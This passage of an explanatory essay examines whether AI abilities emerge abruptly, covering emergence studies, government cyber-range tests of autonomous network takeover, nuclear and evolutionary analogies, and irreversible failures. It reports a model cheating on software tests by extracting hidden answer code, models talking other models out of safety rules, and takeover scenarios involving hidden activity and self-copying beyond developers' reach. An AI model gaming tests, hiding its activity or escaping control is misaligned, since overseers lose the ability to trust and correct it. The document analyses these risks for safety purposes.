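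To check whether pass/fail scoring had caused the clusters, Zhao and colleagues replaced it with a continuous measure, the model's loss on its hardest token in each answer, and still found two clusters. They also found one truly abrupt change, with successful runs appearing once the models had three layers, or two attention heads (the components that select which earlier tokens to use) per layer. The skill therefore had a minimum model size, but it was well below the size at which most runs succeeded.

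They then tested a real language model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with half a billion parameters. Repeating its full training would have cost too much, so they reset its last layers to random values and retrained it 80 times on news text mixed with MMLU questions. When the questions made up 5% of the mixture, most models scored near zero. At 10%, the models split into a cluster near zero and a cluster at 25% or more. Above 20%, they all scored roughly at the level of guessing or better. A version with 1.5 billion parameters consistently reached that level at 10%.

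The split was still there in the loss, but it is little evidence of a sudden gain in knowledge of subjects like law and chemistry. Guessing on MMLU scores 25%, and models in the lower cluster scored less than that because they did not give an answer in the required form. Much of the difference between the clusters came from learning to reply with one of the four options.

Other studies suggest that training usually depends less on chance. *PolyPythias* (2025) describes 45 new training runs of the Pythia models, an open family used in research, with nine random seeds at each of five sizes up to 410 million parameters. Training was generally similar across seeds, apart from a few outliers. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) found that larger models trained from different seeds became more alike again late in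 training, while smaller ones never did.

These findings are compatible with the clusters. In the Qwen experiment, the 80 models' overall training losses formed a single cluster, and only their exam results split. Luck may therefore have a large effect on whether a model learns a particular skill, at sizes just large enough to learn it, while having little effect on the model's general quality.

### Abrupt learning inside a single training run

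In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for the moment when a skill appears. They tested copies saved throughout training, using ten seeds for each of five Pythia model sizes. In one task the model saw a sequence of numbers, then the start of the same sequence again, and had to give the next number. The answer was a single token, so L was 1 and the p^L argument could not explain a jump.

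The probability of the right token stayed very low for much of training, then rose abruptly between one saved copy of the model and the next. The timing of this jump varied from seed to seed, and it came earlier on average in larger models. All ten models at each of the two largest sizes learned the task, but some of the small models never did.

Baherwani and colleagues also found a cause for the jump. To repeat a sequence, a model has to use information from the right earlier place in it, and its attention heads select that place. Just before the jump, the relevant heads spread their attention almost evenly over the text, but just after it they focused on the previous token and the token to be copied. Transferring the attention patterns of 16 heads from the later version of the model into the earlier one made the earlier version largely able to do the task, which is stronger evidence of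 a real change than any curve of scores.

The graph could hide gradual progress, because a probability that rises from one in a million to one in a thousand looks flat on an ordinary scale, even though it has grown a thousandfold. The loss would register such growth because it is logarithmic, and the researchers also found long plateaus and sudden drops in the loss when they trained small models on artificial puzzles. The main limitation is that all the Pythia models had fewer than a billion parameters and the tasks were elementary.

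A model's overall loss can fall smoothly even if the model learns individual skills abruptly. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) explains that the loss is an average over a huge number of examples, and breakthroughs on different examples come at different times. If a model learned a thousand equally important skills, each in an instant and at a different moment, its average score would rise by a tenth of a percentage point at a time. The study separated the loss on individual examples and found many abrupt breakthroughs that the average had hidden.

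An abrupt change can be predictable, although the 2022 definition combined abruptness with unpredictability. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) studies induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. A formula using only the amount of text per training step and how that text was divided into passages accounted for about 97% of the variation in when these heads appeared. The timing varied little across three random seeds.

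### Which jumps disappear and which remain

Two studies that Berti and colleagues review reached different but compatible results. Sun and Wang (2025) compared thousands of publicly available models on 12 benchmarks and found no sharp transition on any of them. Gu and colleagues (2025) trained models on a large body of web text mixed with invented biographies, and found that the models began to remember the biographies abruptly as either model size or the share of biographies increased, even when they measured the loss. Both results can hold because Sun and Wang fitted curves to a large population of models with different designs and training. Like the share of successful runs in the addition experiment, such an average can be smooth even if individual models acquire a skill suddenly.

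| Reported jump | What finer measurement found |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 on multi-digit arithmetic | Gradual improvement with partial credit |
| LaMDA on multiple-choice tasks | Gradual under the Brier score, though Du and colleagues think only the largest model beat chance |
| Exam questions in MMLU and C-Eval | Chance until the loss is low enough, then a gradual climb |
| Adding numbers longer than those in training | Each run tends to succeed or fail, while the share that succeeds rises mostly gradually |
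| Repeating a sequence, in small models | An abrupt change within one run, at a time that depends on the seed |
| Remembering invented biographies | An abrupt change as the model or the share of biographies grows |

The claim that emergence is only a product of scoring is therefore no longer tenable, and neither is the original claim that abilities switch on at a fixed model size. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review published in November 2026, concludes that the choice of score explains some reported cases of emergence but not all. It leaves open which changes in behaviour reflect a real change in a model's internal mechanisms.

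*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, recommends several checks before claiming that an ability is emergent. They include using a continuous score, varying the wording of the questions, removing worked examples from the prompt and looking for internal changes that precede the jump. Berti and colleagues report that when Lu and colleagues removed the examples in a 2023 test of four model families on 22 tasks, nearly all the emergent abilities disappeared. Many seemingly separate abilities may have been largely one, the ability to work out a task from examples. For most of the 137 abilities on Wei's list, no one has yet tested whether an identifiable internal mechanism produces them.

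The evidence for the remaining jumps also comes from models far smaller than today's leading ones. The largest models tested had 32 billion parameters (Du and colleagues), 1.5 billion (Zhao and colleagues) and 410 million (Baherwani and colleagues). Repeating a training run hundreds of times is affordable only with small models. A company that trains its largest model once and finds an ability its predecessor lacked may be unable to tell whether the ability came from the model's size or from chance.

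## If jumps come from measurement, does the danger threshold disappear?

The danger threshold does not disappear, although people may have a better chance of seeing it coming. Schaeffer and colleagues' results on partial credit suggest a hopeful argument that AI cannot suddenly become dangerous, because if sudden abilities are only an effect of scoring, a weaker form of each dangerous ability will appear first. But even if abilities develop gradually, their effects need not, because some effects are all-or-nothing whichever score researchers choose.

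### When partial success counts for nothing

Suppose a thief is guessing a ten-character password. A researcher could score nine correct characters as 90%, and that would be a good measure of how close the thief was, but the account would still be locked. Researchers can give partial credit for arithmetic, but no scoring method can give the thief partial access to the account.

Taking over a company's computer network is similar but less all-or-nothing. Intruders either gain control of the whole network or don't, but they may copy customer files or damage a few machines on the way. Across a whole economy the damage may be more gradual still, just as farmers did not all give up their horses in the same year. Companies differ in how well they defend themselves, so a steadily improving AI attacker would defeat the weakest first and the strongest much later.

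This is a good argument for gradual consequences, but it has exceptions. Many companies may rely on the same vulnerable software and so become vulnerable at the same time. A single target may also matter more than all the others, such as the computers on which an AI developer runs and controls its most capable model. Gradual change in the average over thousands of networks would then not rule out a sudden increase in danger.

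### Steps and completions on the smaller network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, has recorded both partial and complete success on the same task. It builds simulated company networks, which it calls cyber ranges, and has models attack them without human help. One range, The Last Ones, has about 20 computers and a planted 32-step route that ends with control of the whole network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the route.

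In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to do so, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, it completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported around 22 steps for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as well.

To see what these averages imply about full success, suppose that every step is equally hard and that an attack ends at the first step the model fails. If the model passes each step with probability s, then

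average steps completed = s + s² + … + s³²

chance of completing all 32 = s³²

An average of 16 steps corresponds to a per-step success rate of s = 95.3% and a 22% chance of full success, while an average of 22 steps corresponds to s = 97.6% and a 46% chance. Raising s by just over two percentage points therefore roughly doubles the chance of full success.

| Model | Average steps completed, of 32 | Full completions | Completions expected if all steps were equally hard |
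|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 16 | 0 of 10 | About 2 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 22 | 3 of 10 | About 5 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | About 22 | 3 of 10 | About 5 of 10 |

All three models completed the attack less often than the formula predicts. This could be bad luck, since a model with a 22% chance of success fails ten times in a row about 9% of the time. The steps also probably differ in difficulty. In the extreme case, one step is far harder than the rest, so every attempt ends there and the average stays flat until a model gets past that step and finishes.

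The step count also rose partly because Mythos Preview completed some attacks. Its three complete attacks contributed 96 of its roughly 220 steps. Its seven failed attempts averaged only about 18 steps, two more than Opus 4.6. The unfinished attacks alone would have shown little change between the two models, even though Mythos Preview could take over the network and Opus 4.6 had never done so.

Still, the step count rose beforehand. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that a later model, GLM-5.2, stalled at about step 11, as far as Claude Opus 4.5 had got. This suggests that the best models went from about 11 steps in November 2025 to 16 in February 2026 and 22 in April. Anyone following the step count in February had good reason to expect a full takeover eventually.

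They would have had trouble predicting when the first completion would come. Extending the line from 11 to 16 steps until it reached 32 would have led them to expect success around the end of 2026, while the formula for equally hard steps would have led them to expect it already from Opus 4.6. The first completion came two months later and did not require an average anywhere near 32.

Once a model succeeds occasionally, further progress can quickly make it reliable. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview, which AISI received soon afterward, completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. An attacker may not need that much reliability. With a 30% chance of success per attempt, five independent attempts have an 83% chance of producing at least one success. On a real network, though, the first failed attempt might alert the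 defenders. The simulation had no active defenders and did not penalize the models for setting off alarms.

### The hardest network

After April, AISI built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, represents a company doing sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and its designers planted no route, so a model has to find its own way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) describes how three OpenAI models found one.

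| Model | Full completions of Zero Energy | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports times and costs that kept improving after the pass/fail score had reached its maximum. Both Astra models took over the network, but the newer one did it in about a third of the time.

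Several test conditions made the task easier than a real attack. AISI tested the models without the cyber safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use. Zero Energy had automated defences but no security team watching for and responding to intruders. A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended. They had no login credentials, but they began roughly where an attacker with a foothold inside the company would. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that the range is smaller than most corporate networks and contains no cloud systems or real users. With fewer systems, an attacker has less to search but also fewer ways in.

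These conditions limit what the result implies about real companies, but they do not easily explain the difference between the models if all three had the same head start. The result may still exaggerate that difference, because AISI acknowledges that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. On The Last Ones, models kept making progress as AISI raised their token budget to 100 million, so a failure at one budget does not show that a model lacks the ability.

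The security company Irregular tested GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on FrontierCyber, a larger set of challenges that use real systems. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 of 226 challenges and GPT-6 Astra solved 86. The success rate rose from 15% to 38%, while the rate on Zero Energy went from zero to 100%. Each FrontierCyber challenge is also pass or fail, but the total rises more gradually because the challenges differ in difficulty.

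The two results fit the measurement explanation well. GPT-5.6 Sol already had a good deal of the relevant skill, which its score of zero on Zero Energy did not show. The explanation supports the claim that the underlying ability develops gradually, with weaker forms coming first, but not the claim that the consequences are gradual. One generation of models never took over the network, and the next took it over in every completed run.

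Even the finer score more than doubled from one model to the other, so the ability improved gradually only in a loose sense. The next improvement can still be large when a test gives partial credit. AISI likewise describes the gains of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April as some of the largest it has observed.

### How much warning did people have?

The early results did prompt preparation. AISI said in April that undefended ranges would soon be too easy to distinguish the best models, and it planned harder ones. The Zero Energy range took five months to design, build and secure. Two models completed it the first time AISI tested them on it. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

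His surprise is strong evidence about the value of partial scores, because few people outside the AI companies had seen as many of them. AISI had step counts and hundreds of results on separate hacking tasks. It had also been estimating how quickly the length of the tasks models could handle was growing, with length measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either estimate implied. AISI wrote that its evidence could not show when AI would reach any particular capability threshold.

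The partial scores gave people months of warning that models would take over better-defended networks, but no reliable date. Such a warning is reason enough for a company to install security updates, but a developer deciding whether its next model is safe to train needs to know whether that model will cross the threshold. The partial scores did not show this for Zero Energy, even though a network is far easier to simulate than a takeover of the world.

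On the day AISI published the result, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre issued *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which told organisations that the progress of AI models changed the risks for all of them. This warning was useful because AISI had run the attack in a simulation before publishing anything. Partial scores helped protect people here, but so did being able to watch the complete attack happen somewhere harmless.

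### Choosing the right partial score beforehand

A partial score gives warning only if someone chose it in advance and it measures the ability that later matters. The Last Ones had a planted route, so its designers could list the 32 steps and count how many a model completed. That count tests whether a model can carry a long attack through to the end. Zero Energy also required models to discover the route. AISI reports that both Astra models did "original and experimental security research", which it had not seen in its ranges before. A count of steps along a known route would have been a poor guide to that ability.

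In AISI's comparison published in summer 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result of any model on the smaller network, The Last Ones, The Decoder reported. It never completed the harder one, Zero Energy. A reader who treated progress on The Last Ones as a measure of general hacking ability would have expected the best model there to succeed at least occasionally on Zero Energy.

A low partial score can be misleading too. The first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested could not complete Cooling Tower, a range that tests attacks on industrial control systems. It got stuck in the office-computer part of the network, so its failure was weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial systems. The newer version completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI cautions that step counts alone do not show whether a model stalls because it lacks a hacking skill or because it cannot keep a long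 plan going. Those weaknesses might disappear at different times, with different effects on what the model could do.

Measurements can also fail just before people need them. Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's longest separate hacking tasks on every attempt, even with a tight token limit. Without that limit, success rates were too high for AISI to calculate how long a task the models could handle. METR (2026) had a different problem when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same setup, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer, so its score depended heavily on how METR detected and treated the cheating. This made the finer measurement least certain for GPT-5.6 Sol, the last OpenAI model that failed on Zero Energy.

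After an event, it is much easier to find a score that rose smoothly towards it, because researchers can try several measures and keep the one with the best curve. Some adjustment is legitimate. For example, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* explains that Irregular estimates the difficulty of its challenges before testing, then revises the estimates using the partial progress that models make. The revisions should improve the next forecast, but they would not have helped someone who had to judge the current model with the original estimates.

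Researchers can avoid choosing the steps by using PassUntil, which Berti and colleagues list among the methods for predicting emergent abilities. It has a model repeat a task until it succeeds, so that researchers can measure success rates too small for an ordinary test to detect. On Zero Energy, a hundred attempts at GPT-6 Astra's median cost would come to about $43,000 and would have a 63% chance of revealing an ability that works once in a hundred tries. Governments and AI companies can easily afford that. However, the method needs a task that a model can complete safely. For a takeover, this means a simulation, and researchers would still have to decide beforehand what to include in it.

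## Do nuclear physics, evolution and past technologies show sharp turns on smooth curves?

Nuclear physics, evolution and past technologies all show sharp turns on smooth curves, but people had far more time to respond to some turns than to others, and few were permanent. In 1942 physicists crossed the exact threshold at which a chain reaction sustains itself, and nobody was hurt. Human ancestors' brains grew gradually for millions of years before people came to dominate other species. Steady improvements in aircraft and rockets led to sudden leaps in speed records. Both sides of the AI debate argue from cases like these, partly because nobody can test a real AI takeover.

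### Crossing the threshold of a chain reaction

When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, and some of them split other uranium atoms. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of neutrons from one fission that cause another. If k is 0.9, a thousand fissions lead to 900, then 810, and the reaction dies out. If k is 1.1, they lead to 1,100, then 1,210. At k = 1 the reaction holds steady, and physicists call the reactor critical. This differs from the critical point in AI because operators can shut a critical reactor down.

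If l is the average time between one generation of neutrons and the next, then the power after time t is approximately

P = P₀ × exp((k − 1)t / l)

where P₀ is the power at the start. The exponent is negative below k = 1 and positive above it, so a tiny difference in k determines whether the reaction eventually dies out or keeps growing.

Enrico Fermi's team built the first reactor, Chicago Pile-1, by stacking layers of graphite and uranium in a squash court at the University of Chicago. With all the neutron-absorbing strips removed, k was about 1.0006. Fermi (1952) reported in *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* that the intensity then doubled about every minute. Many other accounts say every two minutes. Their writers may have confused the doubling time with Fermi's "relaxation time" of about two minutes, which is normally the time a quantity takes to grow by a factor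 of 2.7. Smyth made this mistake in the official history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (1945).

In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008), part of his debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky used the pile to argue that a regular, repeating process can have a sharp turn. Adding one more layer, or pulling a control rod out another foot, could take k from 0.9994 to 1.0006. He suggested similarly asking how many further improvements each improvement leads to in an AI that improves itself. He called the analogy inexact because an AI cannot make the same improvement to the same code twice and has to invent a new one each time.

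### Why Fermi had minutes to respond

If nobody intervenes, the difference between k = 0.9994 and k = 1.0006 becomes enormous, but not within the first few seconds. Power grows slowly when k is just above 1, and delayed neutrons slow that growth further.

Most neutrons in a reactor like Fermi's cause the next fission within about a thousandth of a second. With uranium-235, however, 0.65% of the neutrons come out later, when fragments of the split atoms decay, after an average of about 13 seconds. The average time between generations is therefore

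l = 0.9935 × 0.001 + 0.0065 × 13 ≈ 0.085 seconds

which is the figure in *CANDU Fundamentals* (2004), a training text for a Canadian type of reactor. At k = 1.0006, this value of l gives a doubling time of a little over a minute and a half, close to what Fermi measured. If all the neutrons had been prompt, meaning released at once, the power would have doubled every 1.2 seconds. In one minute it would have grown about four million billion times, instead of by about half.

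Delayed neutrons provide this protection only up to a k of about 1.0065. Above that, the reactor is prompt critical, meaning prompt neutrons alone can keep the reaction growing. At k = 1.0165, the power would grow roughly 20,000-fold in one second. *CANDU Fundamentals* attributes the explosion of the Chernobyl reactor core to such a rise. In 1961, a small US Army reactor in Idaho also exploded after going prompt critical, killing its three operators.

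Chicago Pile-1 used less than a tenth of the margin. Its builders knew about the margin but had not created it, and some other materials have a smaller one. The delayed share of neutrons for plutonium-239 is only 0.21%, according to *Prompt and Delayed Neutrons*, a section of a reactor training handbook. Even prompt criticality does not always end in disaster. Operators of TRIGA research reactors cause it deliberately, according to training material from the International Atomic Energy Agency. Their specially designed fuel lowers k as it heats up, so the burst of power ends by itself.

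For AI, the equivalent of l would be the time one round of improvement takes. Suppose each improvement leads on average to 1.1 more (k = 1.1). If a round takes three months, because people have to run long experiments and check the results, the number of improvements per round grows by 46% in a year. If a round takes a week, it grows about 140-fold with the same k. Slow human steps might therefore protect people as delayed neutrons protected Fermi. But AI companies compete to remove these delays, whereas nobody can make uranium release its delayed neutrons sooner.

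AI also differs from the pile in that an AI's growing ability could change its own k. In the pile, k depended on how many layers the builders had added, and a rise in the number of neutrons did not change it much. Greater ability might raise k by making the AI a better researcher, or lower k if the remaining problems were harder. If k rose, an AI could cross the threshold without anyone deciding to take a step comparable to adding a layer.

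### How Fermi located the threshold in advance

Yudkowsky and Soares mainly use the pile to show how much Fermi understood. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1* (2025), an online supplement to their book, points out that the builders worked inside a major city with no containment building. It argues that they avoided disaster because Fermi had worked out the rules beforehand, and that nobody understands AI nearly as well. It adds that even good physicists can be wrong. In the Castle Bravo nuclear test, a form of lithium that the designers had thought inert took part in the reaction, and the explosion was three times as large as expected.

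The records support a slightly different account, in which measurement mattered as much as theory. Uranium emits a few neutrons on its own, and the pile multiplied them more as it grew. Fermi's team measured the neutron activity at the centre after adding layers. They divided the square of the pile's effective radius by this reading, because theory implied that the result would fall to zero at the threshold. As a simple check, the last column below uses a straight line through each measurement and the one in the row above.

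| Layers built | Neutron reading | Radius squared ÷ reading | Layer at which the line reaches zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 42 | 390 | – |
| 33 | 345 | 178 | 48 |
| 45 | 1,360 | 70 | 53 |
| 54 | 12,400 | 9.5 | 55 |

Fermi used all the measurements to estimate that the threshold was at about layer 56, and the team stopped at 57. The raw reading rose sharply near the end, but the ratio declined steadily enough to predict where it was heading. The early extrapolations erred on the safe side by placing the threshold at too few layers.

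The estimates of critical size made before construction were dangerously high. Smyth reports that the pile reached critical size at three-quarters of the height that the most cautious estimates called for. Builders who had trusted those estimates without measuring would have gone well past the threshold. The team also had more protection than the supplement suggests. They put neutron-absorbing cadmium strips into the pile long before it could become critical, and any one strip was enough to stop the reaction. The first run ended at about half a watt, when an automatic device released the safety rods.

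AI researchers have no equivalent of Fermi's ratio, because no theory predicts which measurement would reach zero at the critical point. In 2008, readers similarly objected that Yudkowsky had no mathematical model of self-improving AI, whereas Fermi had a precise mechanism that made testable predictions. The pile therefore shows that a smooth input can have a sharp threshold, but not that AI has one. Measurements of an AI may also be less reliable than a neutron counter's, because the AI could hide what it is doing. Yudkowsky argues that an AI able to hide 95% of its activity would wait to act until it could hide all of it.

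### Small changes in brains, large changes in power

The brains of human ancestors roughly tripled in size over about three million years, with no great difference between any generation and the next. Humans gained most of their power over the world much later, with farming about 10,000 years ago and industry in the last few centuries.

Yudkowsky's 2008 essay explains this as a cascade. Getting better at understanding others may have helped early humans understand themselves, which may have led to language, then to politics, and then to more evolutionary pressure to outwit rivals. Each change made the next more likely, so natural selection did not have to speed up. Yudkowsky acknowledged that the order of events was guesswork and that he had a sample of one. He also warned against using brain growth to measure how much intelligence each extra gram adds. *New report* (2013), his announcement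 of a longer paper on the subject, suggests that larger brains became more advantageous, presumably because their wiring had improved.

In a written discussion of *Takeoff speeds*, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) disagreed about what this history implies for AI. Christiano claimed that the last AI before a very powerful one would already transform the world. Yudkowsky replied that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the brain technology that people have, but less than 10% of the impact. He added that there was also an almost critical nuclear pile an hour before the critical one.

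Christiano's explanation is that evolution selected chimpanzees for survival and reproduction, not for usefulness. An ability that isn't being selected for can change abruptly while the selected traits change gradually. AI developers do select for usefulness, so if a simple change would make a system much more useful, they will probably find it early, while the system is still weak in other ways.

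Yudkowsky replied that this does not explain away the gain. A fairly small number of genetic changes turned a mind suited to making hand axes and outwitting rivals into one that could learn nuclear physics. So changes with such large effects exist, whatever evolution was selecting for, and AI developers could come across one too.

Christiano's reply is persuasive for abilities that developers measure and sell, such as writing software, but less reassuring about abilities they don't want, such as evading oversight. His own reasoning implies that these unwanted abilities are the most likely to change abruptly, as a side effect of progress on something else. Models can talk other models out of their safety rules without being trained to, which could be an early example.

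The evolutionary evidence also limits how sharp the threshold can be. In follow-up comments collected by Bensinger, Tallinn and Yudkowsky (2021), Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds AI safety work, described a pit that an AI falls into once it is general enough to keep improving itself. He observed that humans seem to be right at the edge, which limits how sharp it can be. People have been about as intelligent as they are now for tens of thousands of years without a rapid rise in their intelligence. Yudkowsky was confident only that an AI well above the level of the mathematician John von Neumann would fall in, and he did not know how much less intelligence would be enough.

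### Would people fill the gaps in what AI can do?

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, raised a different objection to the evolutionary analogy. In Ngo and Yudkowsky (2021), he argued that AI's impact should have few thresholds because people will do whatever AI cannot. Early humans had no such help, and he suggested that their rise would have been more gradual if another intelligent species had taught them culture. AI systems do have teachers, since they learn from human writing from the beginning.

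Yudkowsky agreed that people would fill the gaps but drew the opposite conclusion. He expected companies to earn good money by adding one AI ability to a mostly human business, and to attempt nothing more ambitious. The economy would therefore change little until AI could do without people altogether. He also expected AI to have odd thresholds of its own, because developers can run more copies of an AI, while human brains cannot merge or grow on demand. Ngo replied that it was difficult at the time to improve a neural network's answers by giving it more computing power. That has changed. In AISI's hacking tests, models got further when they had larger token budgets.

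A simple model shows how both can be right. Suppose a project has 100 equally long steps, and AI does some of them instantly while people do the rest. If AI can do 50 steps, the project goes twice as fast. With 90 steps it goes ten times as fast, and with 99 a hundred times. The benefits start early, as Ngo expected, but the speedup grows most when AI takes over the last few steps. Once AI can do all 100, human speed no longer limits the project.

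Events since 2021 have favoured Ngo's view of the early part of this curve. Coding agents became valuable while people still supervised them, and the models that defeated AISI's hardest network did original security research. Yudkowsky had doubted that AI without much general intelligence would be better at science than even an unintelligent person. He could reply that these models have the general intelligence he had in mind, which would leave open the argument about the last few steps. In another 2021 exchange about that stage, Christiano argued that researchers can measure how well AI advances AI without human input, and should expect gradual improvement there too. Yudkowsky expected a level beyond which progress would suddenly take off, as it had for humans.

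Gap-filling also applies much better to ordinary work than to takeover. A company will pay someone to do the step its AI cannot. Few people would knowingly do that for an AI trying to escape human control, although it might hire or deceive them. Criminals are an exception, and their use of AI may reveal some dangerous abilities before an AI could use those abilities on its own.

### Counting jumps in the history of technology

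AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020) is the most systematic attempt to find out how often technology jumps. The researchers looked for likely examples and offered rewards for suggestions. For each example they chose a measure, such as the height of the tallest building, and worked out how fast it had been improving. The size of a jump is how many years early the progress arrived, compared with the previous rate. Suppose a measure had been rising by two units a year and stood at 600 five years ago. If it is now 800, it has made 100 years of progress in five years, a jump of 95 years.

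AI Impacts counted jumps equal to at least ten years of progress at the earlier rate, and called those of at least 100 years large. It called a jump robust if the earlier trend was clear enough for the new result to stand out, which was a matter of judgement. Across 38 trends it found 88 jumps, of which 39 were large and 14 were both large and robust. Those 14 jumps were caused by ten events and occurred in 12 of the trends (32%). The table lists seven of the ten events.

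| Event | Record | Years of earlier progress in one step |
|---|---|---|
| First transatlantic telegraph (1858) | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| The steamship Great Eastern | Ship size | About 400 |
| Paris Gun (1918) | Altitude reached by an object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight (1919) | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 |
| First nuclear weapons (1945) | Power of an explosive for its weight | About 7,000 |
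| First intercontinental missile (1957) | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| A ceramic superconductor (1987) | Highest temperature at which a material superconducts | 140 |

The first nonstop transatlantic flight, in 1919, is the clearest case of a sharp turn on smooth curves. Grace (2020) explains in *Discontinuous progress in history* that aeroplanes had been gaining speed and range since 1903, but could not compete with ships on this route until they could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. By then they were around four times as fast as the record-holding liner, so sixteen years of steady improvement in speed appeared in the record for crossing the Atlantic as a jump on a single day.

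Someone watching the trends could have predicted the missile's jump. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so it needs an initial speed of at least about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic. The fastest aircraft in the same records flew at 288 knots. Once rockets were gaining speed faster than aircraft, a large jump was bound to happen if rockets reached the required speed before aircraft did. An AI that lacked only one of the abilities it needed for a takeover would be in a similar position.

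Some of the jumps mattered much less than their size suggests. The first transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was faster for messages of more than about 1,400 words. Nuclear weapons were thousands of times more powerful for their weight than earlier explosives, but AI Impacts found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar. Jumps were also more common in single features of products, such as the size of a ship, averaging 4.6 per trend, compared with 0.7 for all other measures. This gives some support to Christiano, who expects progress to be smooth in whatever people are trying hardest to improve.

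The measured size of a jump can depend as much on the choice of trend line as on the event itself. The Great Eastern's 400-year jump shrinks to between 11 and 13 years if ship sizes were already following an ever-steeper curve. Grace also noticed that 15 of the trends changed speed sharply at some point, and in 14 of them such a change coincided with a jump. A jump may therefore be a sign that faster progress will follow.

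### From jumps to irreversible failures

The researchers chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so they describe their figures as a loose upper limit, and the study's 32% is not an estimate of the chance that AI will jump. The average rate was one large, robust jump per trend every thousand years. Errors in image recognition, the only AI trend they examined besides chess, also had no jump of even ten years' progress. Grace cautions that two trends are not many.

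The definition also makes jumps almost impossible to find in a fast-moving field. If the length of tasks AI can complete keeps quadrupling each year, as in METR's measurements, ten years of progress will multiply it by about a million. A new model would then count as a jump only if it raised the length from one hour to about 500 years of one person's full-time work. The study would not count an overnight rise from one hour to 16 hours, which is only two years of progress, even though it could be more than defenders were ready for.

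Most importantly, a jump in a technological record is different from an irreversible failure. The first transatlantic cable stopped working after about a month, the Great Eastern lost money for years, and the German army dismantled the Paris Guns. Nuclear weapons come closest to being both, since they made destruction on a new scale possible, but people have survived them so far. Irreversible failures can also happen without a jump, as France's defeat in 1940 shows.

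None of the ten events ended people's ability to correct their mistakes, but that is weak reassurance. Even if each event had a 26% risk of doing so, there would be about a one in twenty chance of seeing no such failure in ten events. The sample also omits the worst outcomes, because nobody would have been left to record a jump that killed everyone.

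## Why might mistakes become impossible to correct?

A mistake becomes impossible to correct when it takes away people's ability to correct it. It might kill the people who could have repaired the damage, cut them off from the system they need to repair, or leave them unaware that anything is wrong. Any of these can happen slowly. The second half of the threshold argument is about this loss of ability rather than the speed of AI progress. Yudkowsky gave his fullest account of it in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, which argues from three historical failures, two in space and one in war.

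### Two lost spacecraft

The Viking 1 lander had worked on Mars for six years when its battery began to deteriorate badly. Nobody could go and replace the battery, but the designers had expected the lander to need fixing eventually and had built it to accept new software by radio. In 1982, engineers sent an update to protect the battery by letting it discharge only to a minimum voltage, instead of for a fixed time after each charge. The update also disabled the antenna's pointing, and they lost contact with the lander. They worked out where the antenna might be pointing and tried to regain contact, but failed.

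The radio link let engineers repair almost any software on the lander except the software that kept the link working. Yudkowsky concludes that the link reduced but did not remove the danger of the lander's remoteness. AI developers similarly rely on being able to retrain a model, restrict it or switch it off. If a model copied itself to computers that its developer could not find, the developer would lose all three options for that copy at once.

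A reader objected that the engineers made their mistake on Earth, where more care would have prevented it. Another pointed out that the engineers had little time, because batteries of that type do not survive being fully drained. Leaving the lander alone could have been as permanent a mistake as sending a faulty update.

NASA launched Mars Observer in September 1992 and permanently lost contact with it eleven months later, three days before its first manoeuvre to enter orbit. In Yudkowsky's account, fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve during the journey and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA's *Mars Observer Mission Failure Investigation Board Report* (1993) gives a different and less certain explanation. The engine had not restarted when contact was lost. The spacecraft was pressurising its propellant tanks in preparation, with its transmitter off as flight rules required.

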